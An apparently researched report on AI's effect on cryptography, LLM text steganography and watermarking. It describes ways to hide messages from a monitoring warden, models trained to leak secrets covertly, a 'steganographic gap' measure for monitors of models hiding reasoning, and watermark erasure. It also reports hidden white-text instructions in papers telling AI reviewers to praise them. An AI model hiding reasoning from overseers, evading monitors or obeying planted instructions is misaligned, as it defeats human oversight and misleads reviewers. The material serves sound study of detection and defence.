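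Other work has focused on RSA. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to run on graphics processors and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the computing time at about 30 GPU-years. Claude contributed to the engineering, not the mathematics. In November, Google DeepMind used agents alongside cryptographers to make it cheaper to forge signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor such keys, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 1024 bits are a legacy size, and Kovacs wrote on 9 November that keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure.

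### The lattice results of November 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so organisations are moving to post-quantum methods, which should resist it. The most important of these use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the point closest to a given position is easy on squared paper but very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Two NIST standards depend on problems like this. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA to make digital signatures. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it to protect messages.

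To save space and time, both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits that structure. Its running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. For very large $n$ this grows much more slowly than an exponential, which is what cryptographers had expected an attack to need.

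The $O$ in the exponent stands for a multiplier that the formula leaves out, and the result depends heavily on it. ML-KEM uses $n = 256$, so a multiplier of 1 would give $256^8 = 2^{64}$ operations, which is alarmingly few, while a multiplier of 16 would give $2^{1024}$. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way. The best older attacks need far less computation, and even they are far beyond anyone's reach.

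The standards also become stronger by adding blocks while $n$ stays at 256, so the improvement for large $n$ doesn't directly give an attack on them. CIRG concluded that the new attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys is the bigger risk.

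CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, but it is not yet known whether the improvements will reach real key sizes. It recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine methods from different branches of mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. Anthropic found no faster attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

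### Weaknesses that nobody has described

Two days later, the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other government bodies issued a more serious and much vaguer warning. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

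NIST (2026) said the same day that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to aggressively speed up their move to those standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. NIST did not say which older algorithms the undisclosed findings affect.

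On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies gave no algorithm, method or exact dates. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

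Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which do a similar job to RSA with shorter keys, may be open to an attack that doesn't need a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack beats its intended strength at all, even if the attack still takes too much computation to run. Nobody has confirmed either account, or the rumours about 2048-bit RSA.

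The official advice is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves and doesn't replace AES. Public-key methods let people communicate securely without first sharing a key. If this move is the remedy, the weaknesses are probably in those methods, although this isn't in any of the statements.

Outsiders may not learn more soon. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that it get a "first look" at future findings. That makes it hard to judge how capable unreleased models are, and a lack of published attacks on a cipher is now weaker evidence that the cipher is strong than it was a year ago.

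### Flaws in cryptographic software

An attacker can also look for a mistake in the program that uses the cipher, without breaking the cipher itself. Suppose a program makes its AES keys from the current date and time, in seconds. AES accepts any 128-bit key, and the ciphertext still looks random. But a year has only about 31.5 million seconds, so someone who knows roughly when the program made the key can try every possibility on a laptop.

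According to Anthropic's July post, Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The vulnerabilities came from programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. Finding such mistakes involves reading code and testing ideas about it, which is close to the work that agents already do well.

Of the three dangers, these flaws are probably the most immediate for most people, but they are also the easiest to repair. A library's maintainers can fix a bug in days, and every program that updates gets the fix. Replacing a cipher means changing the software at both ends of every connection, and Britain's timetable for doing this in its most important systems runs to the end of 2030.

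### What encryption still guarantees

The one-time pad is the only kind of encryption that will stay secure whatever anyone discovers. Its key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. The ciphertext QXV, for instance, decrypts to YES with the key STD, to NAY with the key DXX, and to every other three-letter word with some other key. All these keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext reveals only the message's length. Shannon proved that this holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Few people use one-time pads, because delivering the key safely is as hard as delivering the message.

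For everything else, security depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can find a fast enough method to recover the message without the key. For public-key encryption, a general proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The evidence for this assumption is that many clever people have tried to break these ciphers and failed. Models can now make such attempts too, and a cipher that survives them deserves more trust, provided that the people running the models say what they tried.

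AES looks strong on this evidence. Decades of attempts, recently including about a billion tokens of Claude's output, have produced no published attack that comes close to breaking the full cipher. If the key is random and stays secret, and the software is sound, a model that intercepts an AES ciphertext can learn roughly how long the message was and perhaps who sent it, but not what it says. RSA and elliptic curves now deserve less confidence for anything that must stay secret for years. ML-KEM is the better choice despite the lattice results, preferably in a hybrid with an older method so that an attacker has to break both.

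Changing the cipher doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. An eavesdropper can keep the ciphertext and try again when a better attack comes out, as with old copies of an obfuscated program. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic. Anyone who stored the rest, or anything sent before the change, will be able to read it if they later learn how to break the older methods.

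## Messages hidden in ordinary text

Here is an email that hides a time.

> Nice to see you on Sunday. Our train home was late, as usual. Oscar sends his love. Next time we'll bring the cake.

The first letters of the email's four sentences spell NOON, an acrostic like the one the monk built into his book. The email is the cover text and NOON is the payload. Someone who reads the email for its meaning will probably miss the payload, because the two are unrelated.

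An acrostic holds very little, here four letters in 23 words. It also limits what the writer can say. The writer may have mentioned Oscar only because the hidden message needed an O, and a message with an X would have required a stranger sentence.

Most methods for hiding messages in text used to alter an existing text, for example by swapping synonyms or adjusting the spaces. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) review 148 methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* and note that such changes can hide only a little information and that statistical tests can often detect them. Since about 2019, researchers have mostly had a language model write a new text that contains the hidden message.

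### How a choice of words carries information

A language model writes one token at a time, first calculating how likely every possible token is to come next. After "The weather in Leeds was", the words "grey", "wet", "awful" and "mild" might be about equally likely, and the software normally picks one at random. In steganography, the hidden message determines which word is picked. A choice between four equally likely words can carry two binary digits, because two binary digits have four possible combinations.

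The reader sees only the chosen word, and any of the four candidate words would have looked fine. A recipient with the same model and the right key can work out the other options, and so what the choice meant. A model's owner can use the same freedom in choosing words to add a watermark.

Some words are too predictable to carry much of a hidden message. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", a good model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%, so choosing it conveys almost no information. A chatty email can therefore hide more than a list of kings of the same length, because its wording is harder to predict.

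### Cachin's definition of security

Researchers usually describe the problem with a story that Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden suspects a hidden message, the plan fails, even if she can't read it.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for a message. Let $P_C(x)$ be the probability that Alice sends the text $x$ when she has nothing to hide, and $P_S(x)$ the probability that she sends it when she is hiding something. The relative entropy measures how different the two are:

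$$D(P_C \| P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

A scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if this number is at most $\varepsilon$. It is perfectly secure if $\varepsilon = 0$, which happens only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose Alice normally ends three quarters of her emails with "Thanks" and the rest with "Cheers", in no particular order. She starts using the ending to send Bob one binary digit per email, and since her digits are 0 and 1 equally often, each ending now appears half the time. The relative entropy is

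$$0.75 \log_2 \frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

The warden can learn very little from one email. Cachin proved that a warden who never makes a false accusation must miss a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 88% here. But the evidence accumulates over many emails. If the warden waits for 50 emails and accuses Alice when at least 19 of them end in "Cheers", she will be wrong about 3% of the time, whether Alice is innocent or guilty.

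To reach zero, Alice would have to hide her digits so that "Thanks" still appeared three times out of four, in random order. This is possible, and the warden would then learn nothing even from a million emails, but Alice could hide at most about 0.8 digits per email.

A more capable warden would do no better. The warden reaches a verdict by processing the text, and Cachin uses a standard result that no processing can increase the relative entropy. If each text is just as likely when Alice is hiding something as when she isn't, the warden will suspect innocent emails exactly as often as ones with hidden messages. Perfect steganography therefore leaves no evidence in the text for a better model to find, whereas an AES ciphertext contains enough information to identify the message and is protected only by the amount of computation needed to recover it.

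### Why real schemes rarely reach zero

Cachin cautioned that the definition is only as good as its description of ordinary messages. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks like random digits, so it counts as perfectly secure steganography if Alice normally sends Bob random digits. However, no warden would let prisoners do that.

Schemes based on language models usually treat the model's own output as ordinary text, because they can calculate its probabilities exactly. But if Alice normally writes her own emails, the warden may notice that a machine has started writing them. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) warns that matching the probabilities alone may give "a false sense of perfect protection". This weakness probably matters less each year, as more people send model-written text for innocent reasons.

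*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) distinguishes perfect security, which holds even against a reader with unlimited computing power, from computational security, which holds only against a reader with a realistic amount of computing power. Many schemes aim for computational security, the weaker guarantee. These schemes rely on cryptography to make the payload look random, so a flaw in the cryptography could expose the payload.

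Two of the six "provably secure" methods that Yan and colleagues compare slightly change the probabilities of the words. Cao, Wang and Hu showed in 2026 that even a method that is perfect in theory can leave traces when the program that carries it out rounds numbers.

The recipient can also fail to read the message. A model might write "nowhere" as a single token, as "now" and "here", or as "no" and "where", but the recipient sees only the letters. If his software divides the word differently, he may lose the rest of the message. Yan and colleagues compare six fixes. Only one prevents every such error without changing the model's probabilities, and it reduces how much hidden information the text can carry. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (November 2026) presents a method that removes both the errors and that loss, and acknowledges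 that the method makes covert misuse practical too.

Most of these are engineering problems, and people are solving them. Detection has received less attention. Yan and colleagues found 60 detection methods but describe those based on large language models as recent and relatively underexplored.

### A text hidden in another of the same length

A hidden message no longer has to be much shorter than the text that hides it. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), Norelli and Bronstein hid a paragraph attacking Julius Caesar inside a recipe for roast boar, and then inside a speech praising Caesar. Each cover text had as many tokens as the hidden paragraph, and anyone with the key could recover the paragraph exactly. A model with 8 billion parameters did this on a laptop in seconds.

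To test whether texts with hidden messages were plausible, researchers cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each and had a model calculate how probable each one was. They then hid each of three posts, one of typical probability and two near the extremes, in 100 new texts. All 300 new texts fell within the probability range of the real posts, while random strings of words fell outside it.

That range is wide, though, and Norelli and Bronstein didn't test whether people found the texts natural. The recipe calls for "crêotes", which don't exist, and the speech says that Caesar "should in no way been killed". A careful reader might find either error suspicious, but might equally blame a hurried writer or a small model.

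On average, the model assigned lower probability to the new texts than to the posts they hid, because the payload may require a different word where ordinary writing has one obvious next word. Someone who has both texts can therefore usually tell which is the original, but a warden has only one text and can't make the comparison.

The method produced gibberish cover text when the payload was a string of random characters. In 2,600 trials of hiding messages with language models, Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous (2026, *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*) found that the cover text broke down at 20 to 450 tokens, depending on the scenario.

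Norelli and Bronstein do not claim that their method is perfectly secure, and a good detector might catch many of their texts. But their result shows that a text can be fluent and relevant, and take the side a censor favors, while every word helps encode a hidden message. A censor who approves the speech because it praises Caesar therefore can't tell what message it hides.

### Three different tasks

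A warden may want to detect a hidden message or learn what it says. A recipient who knows the rule for hiding it has the separate task of applying that rule correctly.

To detect a hidden message, the warden has to notice that the text is unusual. She needs to know what ordinary text looks like, but not the rule used to hide the message. Decoding with a known rule is more mechanical. Anyone who knows about the acrostic can read NOON, and the main risk is a copying error.

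A model that doesn't know the rule for extracting a hidden message has to search for one, and the search can turn up messages that nobody hid. If a list has 10,000 five-letter words and all letters are equally likely, five letters taken from an innocent text will spell one of those words about once in 1,200 tries. A model that tries the first letters, the last letters, every second word and a thousand other rules will probably find a word in almost any text. Longer messages are safer evidence because they are less likely to appear by chance, just as a longer ciphertext is less likely to produce readable text under a wrong key.

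Some rules for hiding messages are easy to work out. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models secretly trained to leak passwords or other secrets in their replies. In an earlier scheme, simple classifiers recovered everything without the key. Recovery was much harder when the rule depended on a secret key. The researchers also point out that recovering the secret is direct evidence of a leak, and unusual text only indirect.

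With some methods, even someone who finds the hidden message will struggle to tell that it is the real one. In Norelli and Bronstein's method, a wrong key can produce a different message that also makes sense. A sender pressured to reveal the key could hand over one that produces a harmless message and claim that this was the real one.

### What small models hid and found

Most tests have a model hide a message, ask a second copy to recover it, and record whether the recovered message matches the original. If it doesn't, it is unclear which copy failed. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) assessed hiding and recovery separately by adding a program that knew the message and checked whether it was in the text.

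Three small models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini) had to answer everyday questions while hiding a phrase of up to 20 characters. Each model wrote 400 texts under each of six rules, including two kinds of acrostic, for 7,200 in total. A second copy of the model was told the rule but not the phrase.

The program found the phrase in 4,037 of the texts. The decoders missed 168 of these, or about 4%, so a failed decoding doesn't prove that a text has no hidden phrase. In another 946 texts, the decoders returned the right phrase although the program couldn't find it, perhaps because the model had used a pattern that the program didn't check.

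The acrostics show how this can happen. Each figure in the table is out of 400 texts.

| Where the letters go | Model | All letters in the right place | Phrase recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of every sentence | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 374 | 395 |
| Start of every sentence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 316 |
| Start of every sentence | GPT-5.4 mini | 210 | 243 |
| Start of every other sentence | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 338 | 380 |
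| Start of every other sentence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 262 | 288 |
| Start of every other sentence | GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 35 |

All three models recovered more phrases than they had hidden correctly. A phrase with one letter missing is still easy to guess, especially when the decoder is looking for a few ordinary words. GPT-5.4 mini did badly on the second acrostic mainly because 337 of its texts had too few sentences to hold the phrase.

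The models also hid phrases in ways the instructions hadn't specified. In 706 texts, nearly all by Gemini, the program could rebuild the phrase from the words' lengths or first letters. Tailor and colleagues added these checks after looking at the texts, so they treat the finding as exploratory. These matches are unlikely to be chance, because the same checks found no matches for unrelated phrases in 1,500 of the texts.

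Given the same 158 texts with phrases hidden in their word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts, which may have helped it. All three models could decode ordinary Base64 almost perfectly, so they were able to turn symbols into words.

The difficulty was in collecting the symbols. When Tailor and colleagues gave the two weaker models instructions for finding them, Claude's score on 72 texts rose from 5 to 57, and GPT's from 16 to 30. When GPT received the correct symbols, it got all 72 right. Counting letters is the kind of careful copying that models also failed at in the 2025 cipher benchmarks. An agent could do it with a short script, so the study is weak evidence about what a strong agent would miss.

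Text that is hard to decode can still be easy to notice. Gemini hid the phrase "serene lakes" in a text about a sports league, using wording such as "now see each day their huge fame from the grand show". Tailor and colleagues asked a model that knew neither the rule nor the hidden phrase to rate how suspicious each reply was. When Gemini hid phrases in word lengths, its texts scored higher than its ordinary replies in 98% of comparisons. The figure was 72% when it hid them in the words' first letters, using the two halves of the alphabet as binary digits. A scheme that preserved the model's probabilities would leave much less to notice.

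### Recovering a message that is no longer there

Tailor and colleagues then took texts that Gemini had decoded correctly, rewrote them to change one character of the hidden phrase, and used the program to confirm the change. Gemini returned the new phrase for only 4 of the 58 edited texts. For 44 of them, it returned the original phrase, which was no longer there.

Gemini was using the text, since it returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases when the team replaced the whole phrase. It seems to have read most of the letters and then chosen a phrase that made sense. When an edit changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini still answered "media molds us". But when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", where the new word is also a real one, it answered "virtual case here".

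A person might correct "meeia" too, and that would be helpful if it were a typing error. But correcting the text makes the answer poor evidence of what it contains, because the answer doesn't show whether the decoder read every letter or guessed some of them. Its guesses will be worst where a message is least predictable, such as in a name, an amount of money or a password, which are often the parts an investigator needs.

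The usual test compares a model's answers only with the phrases originally hidden, so it would have counted all 44 of these Gemini answers as successes. Anyone using a model to find hidden messages should ask it for the exact letters and their positions, then check them with a program. One model and 58 edits can't show how common the problem is, but models have filled gaps in a similar way when reading ciphers and malware.

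### Measuring who finds a text useful

A warden can observe how a text helps its recipient, even when the text looks ordinary. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, February 2026) turns this idea into a measurement. The paper focuses mainly on models that might hide part of their computation in their reasoning traces.

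The measurement needs a task with a score and two readers of similar ability. The receiver may be able to decode the text, while the sentinel is a trusted model that doesn't know the code. Each does the task with and without the text. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is how much the text improves the receiver's score, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is how much it improves the sentinel's, the steganographic gap is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

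Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can get at.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin that is turned over several times, and to write code words in its notes instead of "heads" and "tails". The notes improved the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. They improved the accuracy of a sentinel that knew half the code words by 37 points. The gap of 15 points is 29% of the notes' usefulness to the model. For a sentinel that knew none of the code words, the gap was 92%.

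In a test with a simpler code, however, the longer a sentinel reasoned about the notes, the more often it worked out the code words and the smaller the gap became. Intelligence helped here because the code was simple and the notes had to make sense as an account of a coin.

The gap can in principle reveal even a perfectly secure message, because it measures the receiver's behaviour as well as the text. This doesn't contradict Cachin's theorem, which assumes a warden who sees only the text. But detection depends on choosing the right task. Anwar and colleagues applied ROT13, which leaves digits unchanged, to reasoning traces. The gap was close to zero on maths problems, because the sentinel could still use the numbers to solve them. With the same traces, the gap was large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested.

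A subtle signal doesn't always produce a gap between the trained and untrained models. The team trained a model to summarise loan applications in a gloomier tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. An untrained model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, so by this definition the summaries contained no hidden information.

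The method works only if an investigator can give the receiver the same text again, score its decisions safely, and see the effect soon enough to measure it. That is realistic for an AI model in a laboratory, but the warden can't make Bob take the test. The test would also miss a message that affects decisions only a month later. Because the experiments used the researchers' own codes, they show that the measurement gives sensible results on those codes, but not that it will catch a model that is trying to avoid it.

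### Destroying a message without reading it

A warden who can't find hidden messages can try to destroy them all by paraphrasing every text. This usually works if the payload depends on the exact words. Rufail, Dash and colleagues (2026) note in *Synchronized Logit Steering* that paraphrasing can destroy a hidden message while keeping the apparent meaning. The email at the start of this section would lose NOON if someone changed its first sentence to "It was lovely to see you on Sunday."

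The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" reworded one cablegram by hand. A language model can reword every message that passes through a system, including those with perfectly secure hidden payloads, without the warden learning which messages carried one.

Some hidden messages survive paraphrasing. If "Auntie has a cold" means "meet at noon", a paraphrase that still says the aunt has a cold also keeps the message. Anwar and colleagues cite hiding methods designed to withstand paraphrasing. They also trained a paraphraser to rewrite the coin-tossing notes so that the sentinel could use them too, which almost closed the gap without making the notes less useful to the receiver.

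Paraphrasing changes even messages that have nothing hidden in them. That may be acceptable for notes passed between two AI models, but not for a contract, a poem or a program. Paraphrasing is also unlikely to fully block unintentional signals, such as the traits that one model can pass to another through training data.

### Text that people can't see

All these methods hide a payload in visible text. A cruder method hides the text itself from people while leaving it readable by machines. White letters on a white page are invisible, but software that extracts the text from the file usually ignores the colour. Very small type and characters with no width on the screen work in a similar way. Yan and colleagues class such tricks as format-based methods. These methods are much older than language models, but the machine may now act on the hidden text it reads.

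In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white or tiny text to tell AI models to review the papers favourably. They relied on reviewers to paste a paper into a chatbot instead of reading it. A co-author of one paper defended the instructions as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI.

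This reverses the usual arrangement, because the machine easily reads the message and the person misses it. The protection is also very weak, because a program can compare the text in the file with the text on the page, and anything found only in the file is worth checking.

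## Watermarks in AI-generated text and images

Text from a language model can also carry a watermark in the model's choices between equally good words. The watermark only has to show whether a particular model wrote the text, and spreading that yes-or-no answer over hundreds of words leaves much fainter traces than a hidden message does. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now mark their text this way, and EU law requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce. A capable model usually can't detect such a watermark, but it can destroy one by rewriting the text.

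### Counting preferred words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method that many later ones build on. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into preferred tokens and the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the preferred tokens. This often determines whether the model writes "grey" or "wet", but it hardly ever stops the model from writing "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius".

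A detector with the key repeats the division and counts the preferred tokens. It doesn't need the model. Suppose the key prefers a share $g$ of the vocabulary at each step, and the text has $T$ tokens. Someone who writes without the key will use about $gT$ preferred tokens by chance, give or take $\sqrt{Tg(1-g)}$. If the detector counts $c$ of them, the score is

$$z = \frac{c - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

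With $g = 0.25$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 preferred tokens, give or take 6. A watermarked text might contain 90, so $z = 40/\sqrt{37.5}$, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if $z$ is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three unmarked texts out of 100,000. If someone rewrites the text and the new version has 56 preferred tokens, $z$ falls to about 1.0, a score that roughly one unmarked text in six would reach by chance.

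In one test, 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts had a detection score above 4. Most of the texts that scored lower were ones where the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reproducing memorized text.

The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that using it leads to more false alarms than it predicts. For 90 preferred tokens out of 200, the formula puts the odds of a coincidence at about 1 in 30 billion, while an exact calculation gives about 1 in 1.5 billion. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If the key happens to make "Obama" a preferred token after "Barack", an article written by a person gains a preferred token every time it uses his full name. A well-designed detector therefore counts each pair of words only once.

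### Google's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method Google uses in Gemini. It picks each word through a knockout tournament. The model draws the candidates at random with its usual probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. The key and the previous few words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner of the final round goes into the text.

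Suppose there is only one round, between "grey" and "wet". The winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. A word chosen without the key scores 1 only half the time, and the detector checks the average score for that difference. If both candidates are "Caesar", the tournament can't affect the choice, so it adds no watermark. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds.

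The scores favour every word equally often, so with two candidates per match the tournament doesn't change the model's probabilities on average. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. A small drawback is that with a fixed key, the model's answers to the same question become more alike. Google can also use more than two candidates per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the probabilities.

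Google tried the gentler version on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference in users' ratings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran this test itself and published only overall figures.

### Watermarks that are undetectable without the key

In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed that a watermark can be undetectable even to someone who queries the model as often as they like. Their method lets the model write normally until the text contains enough unpredictable word choices. It then combines that text with the secret key to generate random-looking numbers, which determine the later word choices. Anyone without the key would have to break the cryptography to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. The security is therefore computational, not perfect in Cachin's sense.

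An undetectable watermark can't noticeably reduce the quality of the text, because a noticeable drop would be a way to detect it. But being undetectable doesn't make a watermark hard to remove.

### Noticing, learning, forging and erasing

Neither a model nor a person can notice a well-designed watermark by reading a single text. The watermark favours different words at each token, so there is no fixed set of overused words to spot. Someone who can query the watermarked model thousands of times has a better chance of detecting the watermark.

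One published watermark test gives a model a sentence that ends in a row of digits and has it complete the sentence with a random choice from four words, such as the names of fruits. If a watermark favors certain words depending on the last few tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice in the same way however the sentence begins. In September, Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried ten versions of this test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and found nothing. The test did detect a watermark that Desyatirikov had added to a small model. One possible reason for the result on Claude is that some watermarks skip any sequence of tokens that has already appeared. When Desyatirikov made the small model's watermark skip sequences from the prompt too, the test could no longer detect it.

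In a redesigned test, the model wrote out a 40-digit number itself. The share of answers that named Fable's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another company varied by 59 points, so a watermark isn't the only possible cause.

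Anthropic then added watermarks to the two other Claude models. One model's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern very similar to Fable's, while the other's stayed low. The test probably detected the watermark, but it needed thousands of answers.

Learning the rule means finding out which words the key makes more likely in which places. If this depends only on the previous word, common word pairs appear often enough to tally. Making it depend on several earlier words hides the rule better, but changing one word then changes which words are favored at the next several positions, which makes the watermark easier to erase.

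Forging a watermark means making a text look as if a particular model wrote it. *VOW* (2026), which presents a way to check a text without showing it to the company that holds the key, warns that detectors can help forgers. If a detector reveals enough about individual words, a forger can use a different model to write a text that passes, even when the check is done honestly. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, but this makes it harder for the public to check texts.

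Someone can erase a watermark without knowing any of this, or even that the watermark exists. In the earlier example, the rewritten text scored 1.0 because its new words matched the key's preferences barely more often than chance.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no clever design can prevent this. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text or image significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

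- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes will lead to a good answer that no longer depends on the starting point.

The proof relies on detectors having to avoid false alarms. If a detector rarely flags text written without the key, it can flag only a small share of the good answers to a question. An attacker who moves randomly among the good answers for long enough will almost certainly end up at one the detector doesn't flag.

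The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the company uses. The new text also doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student hiding the use of AI, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade. If a question has only one good answer, the attacker can't replace it with another, but the model also couldn't have varied its answer to add a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks. Average $z$ scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5, and from 3.5 to 0.7, and GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly. The researchers expect progress in AI to favour attackers, because more capable models will be better judges of quality.

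Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They changed texts repeatedly, with up to 1,000 changes to single words or 100 to whole documents. Other models could still tell which of two originals each text had come from in all 4,555 tests, so the texts still depended on their starting points. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of only 77% against human verdicts. On average, the attacks removed the three watermarks tested 26% of the time, or about 10% after excluding texts that people judged to have got worse.

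The test of origins is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text can keep the subject and characters that reveal where it came from long after it has lost its watermark. The proof requires the text to keep no trace of its starting point because it covers every possible watermark, but a real attacker only has to defeat one. The objection about quality seems stronger, but the best judge was a version of GPT-4o, and judges have probably improved a lot since, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

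### Robustness, quality and length

The score can also be written in terms of $p$, the share of a text's tokens that the key prefers:

$$z = \frac{(p-g)\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{g(1-g)}}$$

Four times as much text therefore doubles the score. In the example, $p$ was 45%, so the detector needs only 75 tokens to reach a score of 4. After the rewrite, $p$ was 28%. Even if the extra three points came from the watermark, the detector would need about 3,300 tokens of similarly rewritten text to reach the same score.

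A bigger bonus for preferred words raises $p$, so the detector needs less text and the watermark survives more editing. But it also pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise choose. In *VOW*'s tests, a small model solved 55% of programming problems without a watermark, 50% with a strong one and 54% with a slightly weaker one. The weaker watermark lowered the detection rate only from 99.4% to 98.7%, so a small reduction in strength can be worthwhile.

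Nemecek and colleagues tested the gentler version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each of 500 questions, they compared a watermarked answer with two unmarked ones. Adding the watermark changed writing quality no more than running the model again did. In exchange, the watermark's signal was weaker, as the table shows.

| Watermark | False-alarm rate the detector aimed for | Length in tokens | Texts detected |
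|---|---|---|---|
| *VOW*, with the stronger bonus | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 93.6% |
| *VOW*, with the stronger bonus | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 99.4% |
| SynthID-Text, gentler version | 1 in 100 | 200 | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, gentler version | 1 in 100 | 400 | 56% to 59% |

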